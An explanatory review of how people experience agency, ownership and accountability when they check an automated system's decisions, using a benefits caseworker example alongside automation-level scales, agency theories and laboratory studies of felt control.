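# Making Decisions and Checking Machine Decisions: Agency, Ownership and Accountability

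## Making a choice and checking a machine's choice

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. When that function is making a decision, a person often still checks the machine's proposal before it takes effect. Researchers in engineering, psychology, law and philosophy study whether this person still feels in control and regards the result as her own, how well she checks, and whether others can fairly hold her to account.

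Suppose a delivery driver applies to a benefits office for housing support. His earnings over three months average just under the limit, but in one of those months he earned far more than the limit. The office could have a caseworker handle his claim in any of three ways.

If she decides alone, she opens the file, notices the unusually high month and works out what the office could do: grant the claim, refuse it, grant it for a short period, or write to the driver for payslips. She picks one and sends the letter. If she decides first, she does the same work and records her answer before the screen shows her the software's answer. She can then keep hers or change it. If she reviews, the software's answer, "refuse", is already on the screen when she opens the file, with a line about the high month. She can press one button to approve it or another to change it.

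A caseworker who decides alone generates a decision, forming the options or the answer herself and committing to it. When she reviews a choice that someone or something else has produced, and accepts, changes or rejects it, she is tracking a decision. If she makes her own decision before reviewing the other one, she generates and then tracks.

Generating and tracking are the ends of a range. A reviewer who ignores the software's answer until she has read the file and made up her mind has generated a decision, even though the office only asked her to approve one. A caseworker with no software may generate very little if the office's form comes with "refuse" ticked for anyone with a month above the limit, or if she copies what a colleague decided on the driver's claim last year. The arrangement determines what she has in front of her when she starts to think, but not how much of the decision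 she generates.

Researchers have other names for the contrast. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, which discusses process plants and aircraft, Kaber and Endsley (1997) described a "passive information processor" who observes what another controller does and agrees or disagrees with it. They contrasted this role with direct control, where the operator plans, selects a response and carries it out. Writing researchers call it "reactive writing" when a writer composes by responding to suggestions on the screen.

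"Tracking" has two other uses in the same literature. In laboratory tasks, it means keeping a cursor or a hand on a moving target. In the philosophy of human control over machines, a system meets a "tracking condition" when its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, so the machine does the tracking.

### The steps of a decision

A machine can take over some parts of a decision and leave the others to people. The parts are noticing the problem, forming options, selecting one, carrying it out and monitoring what follows. Kaber and Endsley used four functions: monitoring (scanning displays to perceive the state of the system), generating (formulating options or strategies), selecting and implementing. Their "monitoring" covers both noticing the problem and watching what happens afterwards. It helps to separate these in a benefits office, where they can be months apart. Their "generating"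 is narrower than generating a decision, because it doesn't include committing to an option.

| Step | Deciding alone | Deciding first | Reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | Caseworker | Caseworker | Software; the caseworker too, if she reads the file |
| Forming options | Caseworker | Caseworker | Software, unless she thinks of others |
| Selecting | Caseworker | Caseworker, and again if the two answers differ | Software proposes; caseworker approves or changes |
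| Carrying out | Caseworker | Caseworker | Software, once she approves |
| Monitoring | Caseworker watches the claim | Caseworker watches the claim and compares answers | Caseworker watches the claim and the software |

The loss of options is the easiest to overlook. The software recommends "refuse" without listing what else it might have proposed. A letter asking for payslips could well be the best response to the driver's claim, but the reviewing caseworker will think of it only if she comes up with alternatives herself. Changing the software's answer therefore takes her more work than approving it with a click.

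The caseworker's approval is hard to classify. Kaber and Endsley tabulated ten ways of dividing four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting and implementing) between human and computer, from Manual Control to Full Automation. In a Rigid System, the computer alone generates the options and the human selects. Under Supervisory Control, the computer generates, selects and implements, and the human shares only in the monitoring. If the caseworker's click counts as selecting, she works in a Rigid System with only one option. If it counts as monitoring, she works under Supervisory Control. The click looks the same in both cases, so classifying it depends on what she did beforehand.

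Offices and regulators usually call her job human oversight, meaning that a person is assigned to monitor a system's outputs and given the means to intervene. The characteristic failure in this job is automation bias, which is following a machine's wrong output or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. She would make the first mistake if she approved a refusal that the rules don't support. She would make the second if she missed a typing error in the driver's rent figure because the software raised no warning.

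### Levels of automation

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) recounts that engineers used to give each task either to the human or to the machine. A level of automation is instead a point on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic, defined by which functions the person has and which the machine has. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI systems by risk, starts its history with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. They built their levels by assigning five verbs ("gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells") to the human or the computer.

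In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They also pointed out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and much of the later research builds on this idea. For example, a caseworker who used to decide cases alone now has to judge the software's answer, which is a new task.

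Newer scales apply the idea to AI agents, which are software systems built on AI models that take actions for a user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

- An operator is in charge throughout and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over its work at any time.
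- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. There may be no way for her to edit the agent's output, in which case she has to ask for changes by message.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or a risk that requires her consent.
- An observer can monitor and little else.

The same software could operate at any of these levels. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because a very capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. By that argument, the benefits office chose the caseworker's role when it set up her screen, and it would still have had that choice with a better model.

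*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, presents these five levels alongside an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues that names the machine's role instead of the user's. The word "consultant" describes nearly opposite arrangements on the two scales. Morris and colleagues use it for an AI that plays a substantive part only when a human invokes it, while Feng and colleagues use it for the human when the agent takes the initiative. The caseworker who approves every claim is also not an "approver" in Feng and colleagues' sense, because their approver sees only the exceptions. She is closer to their "collaborator" because she can change the answer directly, though she takes no part in the planning.

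All these scales describe who does what. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports a common complaint, from a later paper by Kaber, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. That is true, and adding finer levels wouldn't help, because doing a step is separate from answering for it.

### Contribution, control, agency, ownership and accountability

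Causal contribution is what a person did that made a difference to the decision. Control is what she could have changed. The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Psychological ownership is the feeling that a text, choice or other product is "mine". Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to others and to bear consequences for it. When someone decides alone, these mostly coincide, so people rarely distinguish them in everyday speech, but for any two of them, one can be present without the other.

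*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) recounts what the sociologist Henslin saw when he joined taxi drivers' dice games in St Louis in the 1960s. The drivers threw hard when they needed a high number and gently when they needed a low one. Their throws caused the numbers, and they evidently felt that they were steering them, but they had no control over which number came up. Moore's other example is the button at a pedestrian crossing where a timer runs the lights. People press it, and when the lights change they feel that they caused the change, though the button had no effect.

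The remaining cases come from the benefits office. Suppose a supervisor orders the caseworker to refuse the driver and to write the letter herself. The caseworker composes every sentence, could have worded each one differently and feels in charge of the writing, but the letter doesn't feel like hers. She has contribution, control and a sense of agency over the letter, without ownership. When the driver appeals, her manager, who was on leave, must explain the refusal to a tribunal. The manager took no part in the refusal, could not have changed it while she was away, felt no control over it and has never thought of it as her own, so she has accountability without any of the other four. A caseworker who clicks "approve" on the software's refusal, when she was free to change it, had control but contributed nothing to the content.

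Three other terms describe what people say and think after a decision. Declared authorship is what a person tells others about who produced something. If the caseworker signs the software's letter with only her own name, she declares herself its author, whatever she privately feels. Felt responsibility is how responsible a person considers herself for an outcome, and attributed responsibility is how much responsibility or blame observers assign to a person or a machine. These can differ, as when the tribunal blames the caseworker heavily for a refusal she does not feel responsible for.

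MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* takes the phrase "sense of responsibility" from the philosopher Hans Jonas and uses it to mean more than a feeling. It involves thinking critically, in advance, about the purpose and possible consequences of an act, and it is distinct from the moral responsibility for which people face punishment. Someone can feel very responsible after a bad outcome without having done any of that thinking.

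"Agency" and "ownership" also change meaning between fields. Feng and colleagues use "agency" to mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and they ascribe it to software as well as people. In the neuroscience of the self, "ownership" often means experiencing one's body, rather than a letter or a choice, as one's own, as in *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* (2026).

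### The feeling and the judgement of agency

Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss divide the sense of agency into two levels in *The experience of agency* (2013). The feeling of agency is an automatic registration of whether one is the agent, and requires no concepts or reflection. The judgement of agency is a belief about who initiated the action. Moore describes the feeling as a background buzz of control that accompanies voluntary actions while the person is thinking about something else. People form a judgement when the question of who did it comes up.

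The judgement rests largely on the feeling, but also on what the person knows about the situation, her background beliefs and social norms. In Synofzik and colleagues' account, judgements and beliefs can in turn alter the expectations that the brain brings to later actions. The feeling and the judgement can also conflict. Moore gives the example of someone alone in a room whose action has an unexpected result. At the level of feeling, the surprise is a sign that she did not cause the result, but she concludes that she did because nobody else is there.

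The reviewing caseworker most readily feels agency over the click. When she clicks and the screen changes to "refused", her sense of control may be perfectly normal. If a colleague asks her that afternoon whether she decided the driver's claim, she will base her answer on other things, such as whether she read the file, whether anyone in the office ever changes the software's answers, and whose name is on the letter. She could be wrong about how much control she had, both in what she feels when she clicks and in what she later tells her colleague.

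Researchers usually measure the judgement of agency by asking for it, often as a rating. They measure the feeling indirectly, most often through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer in time than they were. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) describe the usual procedure in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*. A participant acts, an effect such as a beep follows, and she uses a clock to report when each seemed to happen. Researchers take a shortened interval as a sign of felt agency, but Synofzik and colleagues suspect that binding reflects causality in general at least as much as agency. The method also works mostly on intervals of under a second, so it suits a click much better than ten minutes spent with a file. Little research has directly tested how feeling and judgement interact. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*,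 a 2018 review, mentions a single experiment.

Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that the standard methods miss the part of agency that AI is most likely to affect. Kong divides the sense of agency into three levels by its object. Outcome-level agency is the experience of causing external effects, action-level agency is the experience of initiating and controlling one's movements, and decision-level agency is the experience of originating a choice and committing to it. Decision-level agency can occur without any movement, as when someone decides to leave things as they are. Kong says that researchers have concentrated on outcomes and hardly measured decisions, while generative AI increasingly shapes people's choices before they act.

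This fits the caseworker fairly well. She can move the mouse fluently, see the letter go out because of her click, and still lack any experience of having chosen. Kong so far offers a framework with suggestions for experiments, and that experience may be hard to measure. Kong holds that decision-level agency arises before the action and is distinct from any later evaluation of it. The obvious test is to ask the caseworker about the experience after she clicks, but her answer will then be a judgement of agency, influenced by everything she knows about the office.

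## Theories of how people come to feel that a decision is theirs

When the caseworker presses "approve" and the driver's claim changes to "refused", she may feel that she refused it, that the software did, or something in between. Psychologists disagree about where this feeling comes from. *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan*, a review of how people experience their own bodies, presents three accounts: the comparator model, the theory of apparent mental causation, and cue integration. Kong offers a fourth, which has separate levels for decisions, actions and outcomes. Researchers developed the older three mainly through experiments on simple movements, so applying them to a case like the caseworker's is an extrapolation.

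### The comparator model

The comparator model, which Frith and colleagues developed, starts from how the brain controls movement. As Moore explains it, a person has a goal, such as pressing a button, and her motor system works out a command to achieve it. The command moves her hand, and her senses register where it has gone. If the hand is off target, the motor system issues a corrected command.

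Waiting for feedback before every correction would be slow, so the brain also uses a copy of the motor command, the "efference copy", to predict where the hand will be and what the person will see, hear and feel. It compares this prediction with the goal, which lets it adjust a movement before the movement goes wrong. It also compares the prediction with the actual feedback, which produces the sense of agency. If the prediction and feedback match, the person feels that she caused the event, and if they don't, she feels that something else did. In support of the model, Moore cites the finding that people feel a touch less intensely when they produce it themselves, which is why they can't tickle themselves.

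The caseworker expects the button to move when she presses it and the screen to show "refused", and both happen. On the comparator model, she should therefore feel full agency over the click and its effect, whether or not she has read the file. The feeling should weaken if the screen freezes for a few seconds or shows "granted". The comparison doesn't include whether refusing was her own idea.

The model explains even less about decisions that involve no movement. If she decides to leave the claim open until the payslips arrive, there is no motor command to copy and no feedback to match.

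Even for movements, a match between prediction and feedback doesn't seem to be necessary. *Sense of agency in health and disease* (Moore and Fletcher, 2012) discusses an experiment in which Desmurget and colleagues electrically stimulated the brains of seven patients during surgery. Stimulating the inferior parietal cortex made patients feel an intention to move. With a stronger current, they reported that they had moved, although the researchers detected no movement, so there was no feedback from a movement to compare with a prediction. Strong stimulation of the dorsal premotor cortex did make patients move, but they reported no experience of moving.

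### Apparent mental causation

Wegner's theory of apparent mental causation treats the feeling of having done something as an inference. People can't observe the processes that produce their actions. They are aware of a thought and then of an action, and they conclude that the thought caused the action. Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman (2004), in *Vicarious Agency*, give three conditions for drawing this conclusion:

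- Priority: the thought comes just before the action.
- Consistency: the thought fits the action.
- Exclusivity: no other cause of the action is conspicuous.

Wegner also held that the conclusion is false, because unconscious processes cause both the thought and the action. His account of the three conditions could be right even if he is wrong about this.

Wegner and colleagues tested priority and consistency with a pantomime called "helping hands". A participant in a smock stood in front of a mirror with her arms hidden at her sides. A helper stood behind her, out of sight, and reached forward through the sleeves, so that the helper's arms appeared where hers should have been. For three and a half minutes, the helper followed 26 recorded instructions, such as waving hello with the right hand. Sixteen participants heard the instructions through headphones, and 17 heard nothing. Afterwards,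 participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had felt that they controlled the arms and that they were willing the arms to move. The average was 3.00 with the instructions and 2.05 without. Hearing the instructions did not significantly affect whether the arms felt like their own.

In a second experiment, with 137 students, some participants heard instructions that didn't match the movements. Their ratings of control averaged 1.77, about the same as for those who heard nothing (1.74), compared with 2.46 for those who heard the right instructions. Because participants might have been giving the answers they thought the experimenter wanted, the researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal, as the helper snapped a rubber band against his or her own wrist before and after the movements. Only participants who had heard the right instructions reacted to the second snap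 as they had to the first. This reaction is harder to fake than a rating, but its size didn't correlate with the ratings of control, so it may reflect something else.

A third experiment, with 123 students, varied the timing of the instructions. Participants who heard each instruction three seconds early averaged 2.55. Those who heard it three seconds late averaged 1.71, about the same as those who heard no instructions (1.82). Participants who heard the instructions at the same time as the helper, with nothing else to do, averaged 2.02. The advantage of hearing instructions in time was significant when the researchers pooled four conditions, but this simplest condition contributed little to it. Participants who also made small matching movements under the smock had the highest average, 2.87, which suggests that signals from the body add to the feeling, though it can arise without them.

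Synofzik and colleagues use the experiment against the comparator model, since participants whose arms hung motionless had no relevant motor command to copy. That argument is sound, but their description of the participants as feeling "high degrees of agency" is too strong, because no group averaged more than 3 on a scale that ran to 7. Wegner and colleagues attribute the low ratings to exclusivity, since all the participants knew that the owner of the arms was standing behind them. But they never varied this condition, so the experiments don't test that explanation.

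Like the voice in the headphones, the answer on the caseworker's screen puts the thought "refuse" in her mind just before the refusal goes out. Priority and consistency hold, so she should feel some authorship of the refusal even though the thought came from the software. Exclusivity doesn't hold, because she can see that the software proposed the answer, so she should feel less authorship than a colleague who decides alone. She should feel more if the office made the software less conspicuous, for instance by having it fill in the form without displaying a recommendation. If the software refused the claim overnight and she found out in the morning, the thought would come too late to have any effect.

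Synofzik and colleagues object that inferring agency after the event would be too slow and error-prone for everyday movement, where the brain must continuously separate the sensations it causes from all others. Crickets also make this distinction, presumably without any concept of authorship. The objection is strong against Wegner's theory as an account of the feeling of agency. It is much weaker for the judgement of agency, where Synofzik and colleagues themselves think inferences of Wegner's kind may be essential. When a colleague asks the caseworker in the afternoon whether she decided the claim, she has plenty of time to infer an answer.

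### Choice blindness

If people work out what they chose partly from what is in front of them, an experimenter should be able to mislead them about their own choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) did this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

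Participants noticed the switch at once in only 46 of the 354 switched trials (13 percent). Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was at most 26 percent. Participants detected more switches when they had unlimited time to look than when they had two or five seconds, but not when the faces were less similar. Johansson and colleagues call the effect "choice blindness". In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) secretly swapped samples of jam and tea and found the same effect in other senses. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

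Some participants who missed the switch justified their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had. Raters who didn't know which trials were switched found the reasons for switched choices just as emotional, specific and certain as the reasons for real ones. A few reasons fit only the face originally chosen, so some participants retained a trace of their real preference.

Choice blindness supports Wegner's view that people can be wrong about the origins of what they do, but it doesn't fit his consistency condition well. The participant intended to choose one option and received the other, so she should have felt less authorship. Perhaps her intention was too vague for her to notice the mismatch. Johansson and colleagues draw no conclusion about the mechanism. They measured whether participants detected the switch and what reasons they gave for the choice, but did not ask how much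 it felt like their own.

Suppose the benefits office asks the caseworker to type a reason for each approval, and she writes "earned over the limit in March". If people can give confident, detailed reasons for choosing faces they had actually rejected, her reason is weak evidence that she weighed the claim before she clicked. The comparison is limited because she has a file and rules to consult, whereas nobody can look up which face is more attractive. If she had written "ask for payslips" beforehand, she would probably notice a refusal in her name.

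### Cue integration

Moore and Fletcher argue that the comparator model and Wegner's theory each cover some of the cues the brain uses, which include motor predictions, bodily sensations, earlier thoughts, visible results and background beliefs. According to cue integration, the brain combines these cues and gives more weight to the reliable ones. The idea comes from research on perception. When people judge an object's size by sight and touch together, they rely mostly on sight, but they rely more on touch if an experimenter makes the object harder to see.

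In the simplest version, the estimate is a weighted average of the cues:

estimate = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²)

Here xᵢ is the value that cue i suggests, and σᵢ² is its variance, meaning how much that value would fluctuate if the person consulted the cue repeatedly. A cue with a small variance is reliable and has a large weight. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose the caseworker has two cues about how far the refusal was her own decision, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). The first cue, "I pressed approve", has a value of 1 and a variance of 0.25. The second, "I had thought of this already", has a value of 0.2 because she had barely considered refusing before she saw the screen. On the day, she remembers this clearly, so the variance of the second cue is only 0.04. Some weeks later, her memory of it is less clear and the variance has risen to 1. These numbers are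 invented for illustration, and nobody has measured such values in an office.

| | Value | Variance on the day | Weight on the day | Variance weeks later | Weight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I pressed approve" | 1 | 0.25 | 4/29 = 0.14 | 0.25 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| "I had thought of this already" | 0.2 | 0.04 | 25/29 = 0.86 | 1 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Estimate | | | 0.31 | | 0.84 |

Her contribution to the refusal and the content of the memory are the same in both cases. Only the memory's reliability has changed, yet the combined estimate rises from 0.31 to 0.84. Its variance also rises, from about 0.03 to 0.20, so she should be less sure of the higher figure.

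*Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* describes an experiment with a virtual hand in which participants' ratings of agency changed with the amount of visual noise, but apparently without their monitoring how uncertain they were. If memory works in a similar way, the caseworker could come to feel that the decision was hers without noticing that she had forgotten the evidence that it wasn't.

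Moore and Fletcher also include a person's prior beliefs. Suppose the caseworker believes the software makes all the decisions in her office, and this belief is another cue with value 0 and variance 0.25. Adding it lowers the estimate on the day only slightly, from 0.31 to 0.27. It lowers the estimate weeks later from 0.84 to 0.47, because by then she has little reliable evidence to outweigh the belief. What the office tells its staff about their role could therefore matter most for claims they no longer remember well.

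Legaspi and Toyoizumi (2019), in *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency*, built a fuller model along these lines, in which reliable sensory cues can produce a sense of agency even for an action the person did not intend. A caseworker who clicks "approve" out of habit when she meant to open the next file could still feel that she caused the refusal.

Cue integration can also accommodate choice blindness. The photograph in a participant's hand is a clearer cue than her memory of an earlier preference, so she relies on the photograph. Moore and Fletcher predict that people would resist the trick better if the internal cue, here the memory, were stronger. The higher detection rate among participants who chose at their own pace fits this prediction, if looking longer gave them a firmer preference.

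Direct evidence for the theory is thin. Moore, Wegner and Haggard found that priming people with a sound affected intentional binding more when a device moved their finger than when they moved it themselves. The theory implies this result, but intentional binding may not be specific to agency. Moore and Fletcher concede that the support is indirect and suggest experiments that vary the reliability of two cues independently. Without such experiments, a researcher could explain almost any rating by choosing suitable weights for the cues afterwards.

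The formula is also hard to apply to the caseworker. Moore and Fletcher explain that in perception, cues can be integrated this way only if they concern the same feature in the same units, as when sight and touch both indicate an object's width. The caseworker's click indicates who submitted the refusal, while her memory of an earlier thought indicates who came up with it. Averaging the two makes sense only if she has a single feeling of "mine" to which both contribute.

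### Separate levels for decisions, actions and outcomes

Kong's framework instead treats the caseworker's experiences of choosing (the decision), clicking (the action) and changing the claim (the outcome) as separate levels. The decision constrains the action, and the action produces the outcome. Kong claims that a disturbance at the decision level can compromise a person's autonomy while leaving her control of the action and the outcome intact. On this account, the caseworker could click fluently without feeling that she had chosen.

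Kong offers some evidence that people can have or lose a sense of authorship without moving. Some people with schizophrenia experience their own thoughts as somebody else's. In an experiment by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, participants reported similar agency over a sound whether they believed a movement or a particular thought had triggered it. Neither finding concerns advice from a machine. Kong predicts that suggestions from an AI will lower people's ratings of decision-level agency and leave outcome measures unchanged, and proposes comparing choices that people form themselves with choices they adopt after a strong suggestion. The comparison is still only a proposal, and researchers have hardly measured decision-level agency.

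Some of the framework's predictions are also hard to reconcile. Kong expects disturbances at the decision level, such as an abrupt change of intention, to spread downwards and alter the sense of having caused the outcome. If only some disturbances spread, Kong needs to specify which, or researchers could count either result as support for the framework. Kong also cites an experiment by Caspar and colleagues in which coercion reduced intentional binding although participants carried out their actions normally. Coercion interferes with the decision, but it affected a measure that researchers usually take to reflect outcomes.

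According to Kong, the feeling of decision-level agency emerges when a person resolves her uncertainty about what to do and commits to one intention. This explanation creates another problem, because a confident recommendation could resolve the caseworker's uncertainty faster than her own reflection would. She might then feel strongly that she had decided, even in the cases where she contributed least.

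Remarks by participants in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decisions, suggest that people can follow a machine and still feel that the decision is theirs. People who saw an AI's reasoning described it as a guide to the correct answer, but they didn't feel that they had given up their agency by following it. One said, "I felt that the authorship was mine". It isn't clear from these remarks whether the participants felt as much authorship as they would have felt alone.

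*Forced Yet Free* (2026) applies Kong's levels to magicians' forcing, in which a performer steers a spectator towards a particular card while the choice seems free. It argues for measuring influence on a choice separately from the person's feeling of having authored it, because neither can be inferred from the other. In the benefits office, researchers could measure influence by comparing how often caseworkers refuse similar claims with and without a recommendation on the screen. To measure the feeling of authorship, they would have to ask caseworkers whether the decision felt like their own, separately from any question about the click.

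A few changes to the caseworker's screen would help tell the four accounts apart. The predictions in the table are inferences from the accounts, and experimenters would have to test them.

| Change to the screen | Comparator model | Apparent mental causation | Cue integration | Kong's levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The screen freezes for several seconds after the click | Agency falls | Little change, if no other cause comes to mind | Agency falls if the delay makes the click a less reliable cue | Only the outcome level falls |
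| She records "refuse" before the software shows the same answer | No change | Authorship rises | Authorship rises, and lasts while she remembers | Only the decision level rises |
| The software's name disappears from the screen | No change | Authorship rises | Authorship rises if she had treated the name as evidence | No definite prediction |

Having her record an answer first would distinguish the comparator model from the other three accounts. Distinguishing Kong's levels from cue integration would require separate ratings of the choice, the click and the result, because a single question about control would produce one number under either account.

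## Laboratory studies of felt control as machines take over steps

Experimenters have tested parts of these accounts on tasks much simpler than handling a benefits claim. They let a machine take over part of steering a simulated aircraft, moving a pointer or choosing a picture, and compare participants' sense of agency with and without its help. Some ask participants to rate their control and others measure intentional binding, and the two measures often disagree.

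### Measuring intentional binding

Coyle, Moore and colleagues, in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, set out the original clock method in full. The participant watches a small clock face whose hand goes round once every 2,560 milliseconds (ms), and completes four blocks of trials:

- She presses a button whenever she likes, nothing follows, and she reports where the hand was when she pressed.
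- She presses the button, a beep follows, and she reports where the hand was when she pressed.
- The computer plays a beep without any press, and she reports where the hand was when she heard it.
- She presses the button, a beep follows, and she reports where the hand was when she heard it.

Researchers typically repeat each kind of trial 40 times and average the errors. If an error is the reported time minus the actual time, then:

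action binding = error for a press with a beep − error for a press alone

outcome binding = error for a beep alone − error for a beep after a press

Total binding is the sum of action binding and outcome binding. In an invented example, a participant reports her press 10 ms too early when nothing follows and 5 ms too late when a beep follows, so her action binding is 5 − (−10) = 15 ms. She reports the beep 20 ms too late when it occurs alone and 20 ms too early when her press causes it, so her outcome binding is 20 − (−20) = 40 ms. Her total binding is 55 ms, the amount by which the press and the beep have moved closer together in her experience.

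In one of Coyle and colleagues' experiments, 18 participants produced a beep either by pressing a button or by tapping their own forearm. The beep always came 250 ms later. Total binding averaged 43 ms for the button and 109 ms for the arm, and the researchers conclude that people feel more agency when they use their skin as an input device. They may be right, but participants had the same control over the beep in both conditions, so a large difference in binding needn't reflect any difference in control.

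The clock is of little use when participants have to look at the task. Researchers can instead vary the interval between action and effect and ask participants to estimate how long it lasted. If participants give lower estimates for the same interval in one condition than in another, researchers infer more binding in that condition. This method needs only one block per condition, but it can't show whether the perceived time of the action or of the effect has shifted, and Coyle and colleagues consider it less robust. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) warn in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that binding is very noisy, so researchers need many trials to compare conditions.

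### An autopilot that takes over one step at a time

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used interval estimates to study automation. Their participants were 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory with no particular expertise in flying. Each watched a simulated aircraft follow its flight path. When another aircraft got in the way, a red circle appeared around it. To avoid it, the participant or the automation had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and engage it with a button. A green light and a short sound showed that the heading had been engaged. After 750, 1500 or 2250 ms, a message and another sound indicated whether the aircraft had avoided the conflict.

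The software always detected the conflict. The experimenters varied who did the rest:

| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets it on the wheel | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision | Software | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision and implementation | Software | Software | Participant |
| Full automatic control | Software | Software | Software |

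After each trial, the participant estimated the delay between engagement and feedback on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. The experimenters had told her the delay could be anything from 1 to 2,999 ms. Each level had a block of nine trials, three for each delay. At the end of each block, she rated from 0 to 3 how strongly she felt she had caused the avoiding manoeuvre.

Participants' estimates of the delay became longer with each step towards full automation (F(3,36) = 26.15), and their ratings of causation became lower (F(3,36) = 46.20). F compares the differences between conditions with the remaining random variation, and values this large would very rarely arise by chance. The change at every step was statistically significant on both measures. Berberian and colleagues also correlated each participant's four average delay estimates with her four causation ratings. They take the mean correlation,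 −0.84, as support for using binding as a measure of agency.

The comparison between the first two levels is the most informative because only the choice of heading moved to the machine. At both levels, the participant turned the wheel, pressed the button, saw the same green light and waited for the same delays. At the second level, the display also showed her a heading that would avoid the conflict. This change alone lengthened her estimates of the delays and lowered her ratings. At the later levels she also had less to do with her hands, so a drop in agency there is less surprising.

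The lower rating may be accurate, because a participant who dials in a heading that the software chose has contributed less to the manoeuvre. The change in the interval estimates is harder to explain that way. The comparator model does not predict it, since the press and its feedback matched equally well at both levels. It also fits poorly with Kong's view, because Kong expects a machine's suggestion to weaken the sense of having chosen without affecting measures of outcome such as these estimates.

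Berberian and colleagues had a small sample, and each participant gave only three estimates for each delay at each level and one rating per block. The correlation of −0.84 is also less impressive than it looks, because with only four points per person, any two quantities that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly. Counts of hand movements or ratings of boredom might well have correlated just as strongly with the estimates. At full automation there was no keypress, so participants judged the interval from the green light instead. The last step therefore changed both who acted and which event started the interval.

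The length of the delay is a more serious problem. Automation changed interval estimates at 1500 and 2250 ms but did not change them significantly at 750 ms, which is long by the standards of earlier binding experiments. Berberian and colleagues suggest that each task has its own "window of opportunity" for binding, which depends on the delays people expect. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. If it is wrong, interval estimates may not be a good measure of how much control a caseworker feels when her screen responds to her click in half a second.

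### Help that leaves felt control intact or raises it

Other experiments show that people can accept a fair amount of help without losing their sense of agency. In Coyle and colleagues' second experiment, 24 people used a mouse to hit one of two targets while software pulled the pointer towards the nearer one. A beep sounded 150, 400 or 700 ms after each hit, and participants estimated the delay. With mild or medium help, the software pulled the pointer only while participants were moving the mouse, but with strong help the pointer kept moving even if they stopped.

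Participants underestimated the delay by an average of 17 ms with no help and 16 ms with mild help. They overestimated it by 10 ms with medium help and 5 ms with strong help. Only the step from mild to medium help was significant, so by this measure mild help didn't change the sense of agency. Coyle and colleagues think there may be a "tipping point" beyond which help makes people lose their sense of control. The evidence for that is weak, because it comes from one experiment whose overall result was right at the threshold of significance (p = 0.05). The researchers also didn't ask participants to rate their agency.

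Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, did find an increase in rated control. They had 17 students steer a moving dot into a square with the left and right keys. The dot responded to each press after 100, 400 or 700 ms. In half of the trials, whenever the dot was already heading roughly the right way, the software ignored any key press that would have turned the dot away from the square. After each trial, students rated from 1 to 9 how much control they had over the dot.

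Students gave higher ratings with this help than without it when the dot responded after 400 or 700 ms, even though the software ignored 44 and 50 percent of their key presses, respectively. Only one student noticed the pattern. At 100 ms, the help did not significantly improve performance and made no difference to the ratings. Wen and colleagues explain these results by proposing that people who reach a goal infer that they were in control. This explanation fits cue integration, because a long delay makes the link between press and movement a less reliable cue, so people rely more on the result.

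Wen and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which help raised the ratings only by improving performance. The full model fitted the data badly, and a simplified version fitted perfectly, but probably because it had no spare constraints to test against the data. The wording of the question also makes the ratings hard to interpret. A dot that goes where someone wants it to go is "under control" in an ordinary sense, no matter who steers it, so a student could have given a high rating without feeling that she had done all the steering.

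Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the amount of help more finely. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably across the screen. The software reduced the cursor's distance from the centre by a set percentage, so at 90 percent automation a participant who was 100 pixels off saw the cursor only 10 pixels off. At full automation, the cursor stayed on the centre whatever the participant did, although it vanished if she stopped moving the joystick for more than a second. The experimenters did not tell participants about any of this. After each trial, participants rated their control and their performance from 1 to 7.

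| Automation | Control rating compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 33% | Higher |
| 66% | No significant difference |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | No significant difference |
| 95% | Lower |
| Full | Lower |

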